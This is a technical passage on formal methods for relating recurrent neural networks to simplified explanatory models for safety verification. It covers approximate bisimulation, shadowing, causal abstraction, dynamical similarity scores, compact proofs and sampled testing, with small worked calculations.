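The map φ pairs each network state x with a model state φ(x) at most ε away. When the network moves to F(x), the model moves to M(φ(x)) = φ(F(x)), so the new states are also paired. If φ also maps the network's initial states onto the model's, the pairing is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε. This follows from the definitions and does not require contraction.

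However, a safety check must then start the model from the partners of the network's starting states, not from those states themselves. In the first section, the copy x → tanh(2x + 0.01) passed a check that Unit B fails, with starts from −0.005 to 1. The partner of −0.005 is about −0.015. When the check includes that start, the copy also falls below −0.5, so the check no longer falsely proves Unit B safe.

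### When such a change of variables exists

A system is structurally stable if every system whose update is sufficiently close to its own, in both values and derivatives, has the same trajectories up to a continuous change of variables. *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees* (Ságodi and Park, 2026) builds on Palis and Smale's theorem that Morse–Smale systems are structurally stable. A Morse–Smale system has finitely many fixed points and closed orbits, all hyperbolic, and its other trajectories run between them. Wherever the stable set of one meets the unstable set of another, the two sets must cross at an angle instead of just touching. As a nearby system gets closer to the original, the change of variables approaches the identity, so ε approaches 0.

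The theorem doesn't specify how small the difference must be for a particular network, and a proof needs a number. Some results come closer to providing one. For maps with a generalized form of hyperbolicity, *Discontinuous Generalized Hyperbolicity and Structural Stability* (2026) bounds the displacement by a constant times the size of the perturbation. In the Unit B example, the constant is about 1.

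Timing is a further difficulty in continuous time, because structural stability lets matched trajectories run at different speeds. Suppose the network and the model both settle into a closed orbit, but the model takes 1 per cent longer to complete it. After 50 cycles the model is half a cycle behind, so no small ε bounds the error indefinitely. Ságodi and Park remove this drift by adjusting the model's period to match the network's exactly. They warn that almost any later change to the weights would restore the drift, and that gradient-based training is unlikely to achieve an exact match.

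They also compare the two systems when both start from the same state. For a Morse–Smale system in which every trajectory converges to a fixed point, they prove that some neural differential equation stays within ε of it forever, except from a fraction δ of starting states. In one example, they perturb dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −2 to 2 by subtracting 0.15·cos(2x) from the right-hand side. This moves the separatrix from 0 to about 0.147, so about 3.7 per cent of starting states lead to the wrong resting state.

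For a safety proof, the location of that fraction matters more than its size. If the exceptional starts all lie in a known strip around the separatrix, one can exclude the strip and compare equal starts everywhere else. But the guarantee outside the strip can be very weak. In the same example, the error bound is Kν/2 for a perturbation of size ν, where K includes the term (e¹¹ᵀ − 1)/11 and T is the time a trajectory needs to get close to an attractor. With T = 1, K exceeds 5,000, so the perturbation must be below 0.00004 to guarantee a precision of 0.1.

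### How one pulse separates the two systems

Both systems now receive an input u inside the tanh. Each starts at its negative resting state and receives a single pulse of 1.905.

| | Unit B | Shifted copy |
|---|---|---|
| State before the pulse | −0.9575 | −0.9555 |
| State after the pulse | −0.010 | 0.014 |
| Separatrix | 0 | −0.02 |
| Final state | −0.9575 | 0.9595 |

Choosing a different partner for the unit's starting state doesn't help. If the partner lies below the copy's separatrix, a long enough wait before the pulse brings it to −0.9555, and the pulse then has the effect in the table. If it lies on or above the separatrix, the copy ends at the positive state after the same wait and pulse. In every case ε is at least about 1.92, which is no better than for a model unrelated to the unit.

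Without inputs, the pairing worked because it adjusted the starting state to suit the separatrix. That adjustment is lost once the states settle at an attractor, and the pulse then carries both to the separatrix without a new one. All pulses between about 1.871 and 1.915 have this effect. For a small shift s, the interval of such pulses is about 2.2s wide, so they exist for any non-zero shift. This is the nonlinear counterpart of Girard and Pappas's requirement that unstable parts match exactly. If inputs had varied, better optimization could not have improved large bounds like those of 2015 for networks with three resting states. Ságodi and Park list input-driven systems as an open problem.

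### Restricting the inputs

The failure occurs only if an input leaves the state close to the separatrix. Suppose every input to Unit B is either between −0.1 and 0.1 or at least 3 in magnitude. If a state lies between 0.7 and 1, or between −1 and −0.7, a small input keeps it within the same range. A large input in the opposite direction moves it to the other side, at least 0.75 from zero. The same is true of the shifted copy, so neither system enters the region between −0.7 and 0.7.

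Outside that region, one update of the unit shrinks the distance between two states on the same side to at most 0.84 times its previous value. The one-step error is at most 0.0086. Let the relation contain all pairs that lie on the same side, have absolute values between 0.7 and 1, and are at most 0.055 apart. After one update, their distance is at most

0.84 × 0.055 + 0.0086 ≈ 0.0548,

so the relation is an approximate bisimulation with precision 0.055. The unit doesn't contract as a whole, but it contracts on each side, and the permitted pulses always move both systems to the same side.

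This proof doesn't cover the pulse of 1.905 or any other input between 0.1 and 3, so the source of the inputs must guarantee that these never occur. It also doesn't cover starting states between −0.7 and 0.7. In a larger network the separatrix is a curved surface, and a similar proof requires finding a set around each attractor that stays clear of the separatrix under all permitted inputs.

The number of memories can depend on the input. Unit B has two stable resting states under a steady input below about 0.53 in size, and one under a larger input. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) introduces an index for counting stable responses, treats low-amplitude and large-amplitude inputs separately, and gives an example in which the index changes with the input.

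### Allowing both outcomes near the separatrix

If the inputs can't be restricted, the model can allow either outcome whenever the state comes close to the separatrix, as Unit B's model with a disturbance did. Zamani, Pola and colleagues (2010), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems Without Stability Assumptions*, give a general construction that produces a finite model when the state space is bounded.

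Zamani and colleagues assume only incremental forward completeness, which bounds how far apart two trajectories can be at time t, given the distance between their starting points and the difference between their inputs. Unlike the bound in incremental stability, this one may grow with time. Every smooth control system with states and inputs in a closed and bounded set satisfies this assumption. For a two-variable model of a jet engine with an unstable resting state, they find that an initial distance grows by a factor of at most 1.42·e^(1.5t).

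The states of the finite model are grid points. From each one, the model can move to every grid point that the original system might be near after one sampling interval, allowing for the possible initial mismatch between the two systems' states and its growth over that interval. The finite model then approximately simulates the original system, with a precision that can be as small as half the grid spacing.

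For Unit B, the model's states are the 201 points of a grid from −1 to 1 with a spacing of 0.01. The unit at most doubles a distance in one step, so an initial mismatch of 0.005 grows to at most 0.01, and rounding adds up to 0.005 more. The model can therefore move from a grid point q to any grid point within 0.015 of tanh(2q).

- From 0, it can move to −0.01, 0 or 0.01, so starts within 0.005 of the separatrix remain undecided.
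- From 0.01, it can move to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, and from higher points it never falls below 0.01. This proves that every start above 0.005 stays positive.
- The pulse of 1.905 can take it from −0.96 to 0, from which it can go either way, so it includes the outcome that the shifted copy missed.

But the model can also stay at 0.01 forever, so we can't use it to prove that the unit reaches its upper resting state. A finer grid doesn't remove this false behaviour, since the model can always stay at the grid point next to 0.

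Zamani and colleagues design their finite models for finding controllers. A controller that works on the finite model yields one for the original system, but the original may have a controller even if the finite model has none. Verification has the same asymmetry. The finite model is also not a close bisimulation of the unit, because it allows two outcomes 1.9 apart where the unit has only one.

When a change in input can cancel the model's error, Julius and colleagues' tolerance for differences in labels, here the inputs, offers a more efficient version. The shifted copy behaves exactly like Unit B if each of its inputs is 0.02 lower. With a label tolerance of 0.02, the two are therefore bisimilar with precision 0, even under the pulse of 1.905. A check on the copy must then cover every input sequence within 0.02 of a permitted one. This works only for errors that enter the network where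 its inputs do.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

A third option is to limit the claim to a fixed number of steps. The error bound e(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) from the contraction argument still holds when L is above 1, but it then grows without limit as t increases.

For Unit B and its copy, L = 2 and e = 0.02, so the bound is 0.14 after three steps and 0.62 after five. The runs from −0.01 are actually 0.14 and 0.60 apart at those times, so the bound is nearly tight. After seven steps it exceeds 2 and is useless. Halving the one-step error e delays this by only about one step.

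### Precision that depends on the state

So far, ε has been the same everywhere. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) lets it vary with the state. A user specifies how close a state x must be to a model state x̂, and every pair in the relation must meet that requirement. The rest of the definition is unchanged. The systems in the paper have no inputs, and the models are deterministic.

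They illustrate the benefit with x → 2x on the interval from 1 to 16. For a uniform precision of 1, the smallest finite model has 16 states. Between 8 and 16 it needs four states, each covering a width of 2. Between 4 and 8 it also needs four, each covering a width of 1, because every difference doubles at the next step. The same reasoning gives four more between 2 and 4 and four more between 1 and 2.

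If the required precision instead loosens linearly from 0.5 at x̂ = 1 to 3 at x̂ = 13, a model whose precision varies with x̂ needs only 8 states. A uniform model needs 32, because it must meet the strictest value everywhere.

No uniform precision works on the unbounded interval from 1 upwards, because doubling makes differences grow without limit. With a precision of x̂/3, however, the points 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and so on form a valid model. The first point represents all states from 1 to 2, the second represents those from 2 to 4, and doubling maps each interval exactly onto the next. The model has a countably infinite number of states.

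In these examples, the “closer” a model extends to the unstable resting state at 0, the more states it needs. Extending the 16-state model down to 0.5 would add four states, and extending it to 0.25 would add another four. In one dimension, each halving of the distance to 0 therefore adds a fixed number of states, and including 0 itself would take infinitely many.

Letting the precision vary doesn't fix the pulse example. Once two paired states reach opposite resting states, they stay about 1.92 apart, so the precision would have to be that loose even at the resting states.

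#### The existence theorem and its scope

Coppola and colleagues use a condition called incremental uniform boundedness. The distance between two trajectories must never exceed α(d), where d is the distance between their starting points and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Trajectories that start close enough together must therefore stay close forever, though they need not converge. The main theorem applies to a system that meets this condition and has a stable resting state that attracts all nearby states, restricted to a closed and bounded set inside that state's basin. For every precision function with positive values, such a system has a finite, approximately bisimilar model.

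The proof relies on all trajectories reaching a small neighbourhood of the resting state within some fixed number of steps. Only finitely many errors can build up before then, and smaller cells make their total as small as required. A single cell that trajectories never leave covers the neighbourhood. A corollary replaces the resting state with the condition that every trajectory leaves the set within a fixed number of steps, as trajectories of x → 2x do on the interval from 1 to 16.

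Unit B fails the boundedness condition on any interval around 0, because trajectories that start on opposite sides of 0 end up 1.9 apart, however close together they start. It meets the condition on the interval from 0.01 to 1, so the theorem gives a model for each basin outside a strip around the separatrix.

The theorem extends incremental stability less than it seems to. Inside one basin, on a closed and bounded set, all trajectories approach the resting state at some common rate. Combined with the boundedness condition, this already implies incremental global asymptotic stability on that set. The paper's own example of a system without that property is

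x → 0.5x, y → 0.5y + 0.5x²,

with x from −0.5 to 3 and y from −0.5 to 5. Two trajectories can indeed move apart at first, but incremental stability permits that. A short calculation shows that after k steps their distance is at most 14·2⁻ᵏ times the initial distance. The practical gains are the varying precision and an algorithm that doesn't require a Lyapunov function.

The algorithm clusters sampled transitions to place the model's states, then chooses how large a region to pair with each one. As in neural abstraction, a solver (Z3) searches for violations. If it finds any, the algorithm adjusts the regions, or splits cells when no adjustment works. All the test systems have two dimensions.

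| System | States in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rotation with shrinking | 30 | About 6 seconds |
| The same system, tighter precision | 200 | About 18 seconds |
| Linear system that needs 400 states on a uniform grid | 171 | About 17 seconds |
| The quadratic system above | 400 | 118 seconds |
| A system whose update has a corner | 300 | 56 seconds |

Checking takes most of the time and scales poorly with dimension. Z3 is usually fast only on low-degree polynomials with fewer than six to eight variables, so a network of tanh units would need a different solver. Coppola and colleagues leave systems with unstable equilibria to future work and propose handling them by allowing several next states. That would cover saddles between memories but would also produce false alarms.

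### Lines of fixed points

Some networks store a continuous quantity, such as a direction, along a line or ring of fixed points. Errors across the line die out, but errors along it persist. With L = 1 in the error sum, a one-step error of e gives a bound of t·e after t steps, so an error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.5 after 500 steps. The maps x → x and z → z + 0.001 reach exactly this difference when they start at the same point, so the bound is sharp.

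Exact lines of fixed points are also fragile. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron ring network, which left only 2 to 12 isolated fixed points in place of the ring. A model with a perfect ring is therefore almost never structurally stable, and no change of variables can match its infinitely many fixed points to the finite number in the perturbed network.

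If the motion towards a ring of slow motion is sufficiently faster than any motion along it, Fenichel's theorem guarantees that a small enough perturbation leaves an attracting ring close to the original. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same theorem to the slow line in a network trained on a context-dependent decision task. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) describes the resulting motion as a rapid approach to a surface, followed by a very slow drift towards a point attractor.

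Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the fastest drift along such a slow ring has speed η, some correction of size at most η turns the ring into a true continuous attractor. This ideal attractor is then a reduced model with a known worst-case error, and a stored value drifts by at most η·t in time t, on average over the ring.

They tested this on plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units, trained with noise to remember or update an angle. In the networks that performed well on the updating task, the memory error after the 256 training steps stayed within the predicted bound. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026), a trained memory network had a maximum drift speed of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, so over 500 units of time it could drift by at most about 0.05 to 0.5.

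Most of the networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained had alternating stable points and saddles on the ring, so a stored angle drifts only as far as the next stable point. With eight evenly spaced stable points, the error never exceeds π/8, or 22.5 degrees. Ságodi and Park use this limit on drift to approximate a continuous attractor for unlimited time, placing stable points less than ε/2 apart.

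Inputs again undo the guarantee, as a small calculation shows. Let the ideal memory be θ → θ + u and the network

θ → θ + u − 0.001·sin(8θ),

which has eight stable angles when u = 0. Start both at 0 with a steady input of 0.0005 per step. The ideal memory moves 0.5 radians in 1,000 steps, while the network gets stuck before 0.07. After about 6,300 steps the two angles are nearly opposite. The bound t·e still holds, but the one that didn't depend on time has gone.

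If the perturbed ring has no fixed points, the angle drifts around it indefinitely. Mo (2026) points out in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks* that the Lyapunov exponent along the ring is still zero, so a measured exponent near zero doesn't show that the network keeps its memory.

Mo also separates weight errors by where they act. For a repeated local linear update, an error of size a along the memory direction can change the differences between stored values by a factor of 1 ± a per step. An error that leaks into the contracting directions with strength c and back with strength b changes those differences by a fraction of only about bc/d per step, where d is the amount by which the contracting directions shrink per step. Over 500 steps, differences can shrink to 0.7 per cent of their size with a = 0.01, while at least 90 per cent remains with b = c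 = 0.01 and d = 0.5. A reduced model of a continuous memory therefore has to be most accurate along the line.

### Chaotic networks and shadowing

In a chaotic network, trajectories from almost any two nearby states separate exponentially, so comparing the network and the reduced model from the same starting state fails everywhere, not just near a separatrix. The comparison can still work if each starting state is matched with a different one. A map has the shadowing property if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any sequence that follows the map to within δ at each step stays within ε of a true trajectory forever.

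The map x → 2x shows why errors needn't build up. Let a sequence follow x(t+1) = 2x(t) + d(t) with |d(t)| ≤ e. The true trajectory that starts at

x(0) + d(0)/2 + d(1)/4 + d(2)/8 + …

never differs from the sequence by more than e. From equal starts, the difference could reach e(2ᵗ − 1) after t steps.

If the reduced model has one-step error e, every run of the network follows the model's update rule to within e at each step. For a safety result to carry over from the model to the network, the model must therefore have the shadowing property. Every run of the network then stays within ε of some run of the model, so the model approximately simulates the network. If the network has the shadowing property, every run of the model has a nearby run of the network, which supports the inference that an unsafe run found in the model corresponds to a real one in the network. In both cases, the check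 must include the starting states of the matching runs.

The correct starting state for a shadowing trajectory depends on all later errors, and in a network with inputs, those errors can depend on inputs that haven't yet arrived. Approximate simulation requires choosing the matching state before those inputs arrive, so shadowing alone doesn't establish approximate simulation when inputs vary.

Shadowing is also closely related to the earlier condition on changes of variables. *Discontinuous Generalized Hyperbolicity and Structural Stability* recalls a theorem of Walters for invertible maps on closed and bounded spaces. Such a map is topologically stable if it has the shadowing property and any two distinct trajectories separate by at least some fixed distance at some time, past or future. This means that for any invertible map whose values are close enough to the original's, even if its derivatives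 are not, a continuous map near the identity carries the trajectories of the nearby map to those of the original.

Many chaotic systems lack the shadowing property, and a model may lack it even if it fits a network's attractor well. For transferring long-run averages rather than a safety property, *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) gives conditions based on structural stability. If a smooth map is strongly structurally stable, a learned map that is close enough in values and derivatives has nearly the same long-run statistics. The change of variables relating the two maps must meet a further condition to preserve the statistics that typical starting points produce, because even a change close to the identity can send typical starting points to exceptional ones.

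## Other formal relations between a network and its explanation

A change of variables gives an approximate bisimulation with precision ε if it moves no state by more than ε. Many methods for comparing a network with its explanation do not limit this distance. They rely on other evidence, such as the effects of overwriting hidden states or how closely two linear fits agree. Examples below without a named source are small calculations, not published results.

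### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, the explanation is an algorithm whose variables form a graph, with arrows showing which variables determine which. Beckers and Halpern gave the definition in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set it out, an invertible alignment map φ rewrites each layer's activations as a new list of numbers and assigns a separate block of that list to each variable. The test has four steps:

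1. Run the network on one input and record the block for some variable.
2. Run it on a second input, overwrite that block with the recorded values, undo φ and let the network finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
4. Compare the two outputs.

One test task is to decide whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair, then compares the two answers. If the left pair matches in the first input but not in the second, replacing the first input's answer for the left pair with the second's must reverse the output for the first input.

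The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every such swap. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of sampled swaps for which the outputs agree. This average doesn't bound the error on any particular swap.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the definition is nearly empty if φ can be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

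- The set of inputs is countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network. Since the activations identify the input, φ can act as a lookup table that maps each swap to activations that produce the required output.

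In experiments, they used small invertible networks as φ. On the pairs task, a three-layer network with random weights reached over 80 per cent accuracy on swaps. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. Accuracy on swaps was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

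The theorem covers only algorithms without loops, so a recurrent network must first be unrolled for a fixed number of steps. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data.

### Does the same argument empty bisimulation?

The relation in a bisimulation can be any set of state pairs, so it can be as complicated as any alignment map. But the network runs without having its states overwritten, and its own readout must stay within ε of the model's. So no relation can make a random network with wrong outputs pass the test for small ε.

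A model can satisfy the distance condition and still have the wrong mechanism. For deterministic systems that each have a single initial state, bisimilarity depends only on their outputs. For example, a machine that counts pulses modulo 4 and outputs whether the count is odd is exactly bisimilar to one that flips a single bit at each pulse and outputs that bit. A network that is bisimilar to the counter therefore need not count to four. Bisimulation is about as permissive about mechanism as causal abstraction with unrestricted maps. Bisimulation still supports safety conclusions because these concern only the outputs.

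This protection disappears if researchers can choose the observation after training. For example, the unit x → (x + u)/3, started at 0, where u is 2 for a pulse and 1 otherwise, stores its inputs in the base-3 digits of x, latest first. A decoder could use these digits to compute whether the number of pulses is odd. With the decoder's output as the observation, the unit is exactly bisimilar to the bit-flipping machine. Other decoders would make it bisimilar to any other deterministic machine with the same inputs.

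Limiting the decoder's slope rules this out. Two sequences of ten inputs that differ only in the first input lead to states 3⁻¹⁰ apart, but one has an odd number of pulses and the other an even number, so the decoder would need a slope of at least 59,049 to distinguish them. Using the network's own readout avoids the problem, since training has already fixed that readout.

### Similarity scores for dynamics

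Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare networks by how their states evolve. The method samples trajectories from each system and joins each state to its recent past, which makes the motion easier to describe linearly. It then fits a matrix that predicts the next step. For fitted matrices A₁ and A₂, the score is

min over C of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖,

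where C ranges over orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

DSA was tested on 240 networks of 50 units, trained on the three-bit memory task with four architectures and two activation functions. A score based on the shapes of the trajectories separated the networks by architecture, but DSA gave distances near zero between them. The small distances agree with earlier evidence that the networks share an arrangement of attractors.

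DSA can also distinguish systems that have the same average trajectories but different dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues showed this with three systems, one with two attractors, one with a line of fixed points and one with a single resting state, using inputs chosen to make their average trajectories match. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) confirms this for a related test, provided the method's settings are well chosen.

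Two similar systems may look different under DSA when different inputs drive them. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) therefore fit x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and compare the matrices [B, AB, A²B, …], which describe how inputs spread through the state over time. They also report separate scores for A and B. In simulations, the method correctly grouped systems by their response to inputs even with only two of 1,000 dimensions observed. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the method to recurrent networks with fixed weights inside reinforcement-learning agents.

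A small score does not bound the distance between trajectories, for several reasons:

- The fit minimizes an average error over sampled trajectories. A region that the samples miss has no effect on the score.
- The score ignores the readout. Two copies of Unit B with readouts x and −x have identical hidden dynamics and a score of 0, but their outputs settle 1.915 apart.
- Small differences in the fitted matrices can grow over time. The maps x → 0.99x and x → 1.01x have a score of 0.02, but after 500 steps from x = 1 the first is near 0 and the second is at about 145.

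*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) also shows that the DSA score doesn't determine whether one system is a relabelling of the other. It gives two systems whose exact infinite-dimensional operators match under the analogue of an orthogonal change of coordinates, but which have different numbers of repeating trajectories, so no relabelling of states can turn one into the other. DSA can also report a large distance between systems that are relabellings of each other, because most relabellings don't correspond to orthogonal matrices.

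Their alternative searches only over changes of coordinates that come from relabelling states. They tested both methods on ten versions of the logistic map, a standard one-dimensional system, using two different sets of functions to describe them. The choice of functions should not affect the distances between versions. The correlation with the reference distances was 0.977 for their method and 0.671 for DSA, but they supplied a family of relabellings that contained the right one. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, instead learn a nonlinear change of coordinates and use it to locate saddles and closed orbits in large models.

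Even a perfect relabelling supports a safety conclusion only if it also keeps the observations close. Godara and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the kind of equivalence a scientific claim requires, and the same applies to safety claims.

### Approximate homomorphisms between transducers

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies machines that respond to each action with a random output and a random next state. An ε-reduction from machine T₁ to machine T₂ maps the states of T₁ onto those of T₂. For every state and action, the two machines' probabilities for the output and the mapped next state must differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest gap in the probability of any event. The starting distributions must meet the same condition.

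Reductions compose, and their errors add. To compare long-run behaviour, Cifuentes takes the largest total variation between output sequences of length n, weights it by γⁿ for some γ below 1, and sums over n. The main bound on this discounted distance is

ε/(1 − γ)².

The discount is essential because small differences at each step can accumulate. Suppose one machine always outputs "ok" and another outputs "fault" with probability 0.001 at each step. Their output probabilities never differ by more than 0.001, but the second has a 63 per cent chance of at least one fault in 1,000 steps and a 99.3 per cent chance in 5,000. Cifuentes gives an example in which the undiscounted distance is 1 for every positive ε.

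A safety conclusion is still possible over a fixed number of steps. The error grows by at most ε per step, so the probability of any event in the first n steps differs by at most (n + 1)ε. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, this bound is 0.051.

Cifuentes mainly asks the reverse question, whether machines with nearly the same behaviour must share internal structure. In general they need not, and he gives a counterexample, a simple process whose exact implementations have no common reduction with error below 1/2.

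The answer changes for predictive machines, whose state carries no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and outputs gives. Each process has a smallest predictive machine. Suppose a second process stays within ε of the first after every possible history, and ε is less than half the smallest difference between any two states of the first process's smallest predictive machine. Then every predictive machine for the second process has an ε-reduction to that smallest machine.

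A recurrent network that predicts the next symbol and then receives the actual symbol as input is predictive in this sense when it starts from one known state. But the theorem's distance equals 1 if a history is possible under one process and impossible under the other. A network whose output layer gives every symbol a positive probability therefore can't meet the condition if the true process ever gives a symbol zero probability. A small error that persists in every prediction also typically makes long sequences easy to tell apart, which drives the distance towards 1. In Cifuentes's example, the two processes differ only in their starting distributions.

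A similar result holds for machines with vector states and linear updates. Near any process that needs only finitely many dimensions, the smallest such machines map to one another linearly, with an error proportional to the difference in their behaviour. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that networks trained on similar data develop similar representations, if the networks contain such machines. Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found a linear machine of this kind inside a modern network.

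### Explanations graded by the proofs they yield

An explanation can also be judged by whether it shortens a proof about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on a network's average accuracy and measure a proof's length by the computation needed to check it. The explanation determines which parts of the network the proof describes in detail. The proof assumes the worst possible values for the remaining parts, so a wrong explanation weakens the bound but does not make it false. The disturbance in an enlarged reduced model works in the same way.

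"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network does this by attending far more strongly to larger numbers and copying the number it attends to.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
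| Split the network into its three paths and check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| The same, with a cruder worst case for sums | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

Shorter proofs need more understanding of the network but give weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter when the attention weights fitted the explanation more closely. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors compound. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Approximating the product caused little error, but approximating each matrix separately and assuming the worst combination of errors gave a useless bound.

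A successor, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), applies the idea to crosscoders, which describe the activations in all of a network's layers with one shared list of features. The error after each layer is at most the previous error times the layer's largest stretching factor, plus a new error. This is the recursion d(t+1) ≤ L·d(t) + e, with layers in place of time steps. For a 33-million-parameter language model, the bounds are informative within single layers but not for the whole network. The paper also reports that Wu and colleagues tightened a bound while keeping the proof the same length, by explaining in more detail how networks compute group operations.

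*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation by its accuracy and simplicity. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of certificate, which guarantees that an explanation would stay the same after limited edits to the dataset used to find it but doesn't bound what the network does.

A bound on average accuracy is also too weak for a safety check, because a proved accuracy of 0.953 allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

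### Noise and sampling

Random noise can push two systems arbitrarily far apart on rare runs, so relations between noisy systems usually bound an average over the noise. In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use a version of incremental stability that bounds the expected q-th power of the distance between two trajectories. The bound includes a constant for noise that never dies out. They relate the noisy system to a noise-free copy, then relate the copy to a finite model.

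Saharsh and colleagues use bisimulation instead of one-way simulation because they want to design controllers on the finite model. They tested the method on temperature control in buildings with six to fourteen rooms. Building one finite model of the whole system failed beyond ten rooms, but combining models of separate rooms still worked.

A bound on expected distance allows occasional large errors. If the expected squared distance is at most 0.01 at every step, the chance of being more than 0.5 apart at a given step is at most 0.01/0.25, or 4 per cent. Adding this over 25 steps gives 100 per cent, so without further assumptions the bound does not usefully limit the chance of such an error in a run of 25 or more steps.

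*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) bounds probabilities directly for networks that generate one symbol at a time. It builds a finite Markov chain that keeps some of the network's paths with their exact probabilities and sends all other paths to special end states. If the kept paths reach an unsafe result with probability 0.02 and the other paths have a total probability of 0.05, the true probability of an unsafe result is between 0.02 and 0.07, and a safety claim must use 0.07.

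Simulation alone can give a guarantee with a stated confidence. Suppose a tester draws N pairs of initial state and input sequence independently from a fixed distribution, and the network and model stay within ε of each other in every run. If the probability that the two differ by more than ε in a run were p or higher, the chance of seeing no such failure in N runs would be at most (1 − p)ᴺ. So 459 runs without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of runs drawn from that distribution fail.

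A test of 459 sampled runs wouldn't reliably catch the flaw in the shifted copy of Unit B. The flaw affects only half a per cent of starts, so the test has about a 10 per cent chance of missing it. The guarantee also applies only to starts drawn from the sampled distribution and to runs of the tested length, so it doesn't cover starts chosen by an adversary.

### Does safety require interventions?

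Suppose a network stores one bit in two units, x and y. Both follow h → tanh(2h + u), start at the same value and receive the same pulses. The network's output is x, but in its explanation the output comes from y. Since x and y are always equal, the network and the explanation are exactly bisimilar.

A researcher can reveal the mistake with an intervention that sets y to −0.9575 while x is at 0.9575. The network's output does not change, but the explanation's output changes sign. An engineer who relied on the explanation to erase the memory would edit the wrong unit. Interventions can also put a network into states that ordinary test runs rarely reach, so they are especially valuable when the evidence comes from samples rather than a proof.

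But the explanation's mistake about an intervention that never happens in use doesn't invalidate a safety proof. Such an intervention can't cause an unsafe output, and the two systems agree on every output that the network can produce from its permitted starting states and inputs.

If hardware faults or deliberate edits can change y while the network is in use, the description of the system should include them. Adding "set y to c" as a label in both transition systems does this. No bisimulation then has a precision better than about 1.92, and the disagreement is visible from the trajectories alone. Safety therefore requires matching trajectories under everything that can happen to the network, while a claim about mechanism also requires matching interventions that may never occur outside the laboratory.

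Proofs can in principle cover interventions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers guarantees for circuits, the parts of a network said to perform a task, that hold over whole ranges of inputs and of values patched into the network. The method relies on neural network verifiers, which can't yet handle the largest models.

The table compares the relations as researchers have used them. The last column gives the largest example discussed here.

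| Relation | Worst case or average | One-way or two-way | Inputs covered | Interventions covered | Largest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate simulation and bisimulation | Worst case | Simulation one-way, bisimulation two-way | Every permitted sequence | Only those added as labels | Linear system with 100 dimensions; recurrent network with 3 neurons |
| Causal abstraction | Average over swaps in practice | One-way map from network to algorithm | Sampled | Sampled swaps | Language model with 410 million parameters |
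| Similarity scores | Average | Two-way | Sampled | None | Simulated system with 1,000 dimensions |
| Transducer reduction | Worst case at each step, discounted over time | One-way map | Every action sequence | None | Examples with a few states |
| Compact proof | Proved bound on an average | No second system | All, averaged | None | One-layer transformer |
| Stochastic bisimulation | Average over noise | Two-way | Every permitted sequence | None | Building with 14 rooms |
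| Sampled comparison | Share of runs, with stated confidence | Two-way | Sampled | Only if sampled | Any system that one can simulate |
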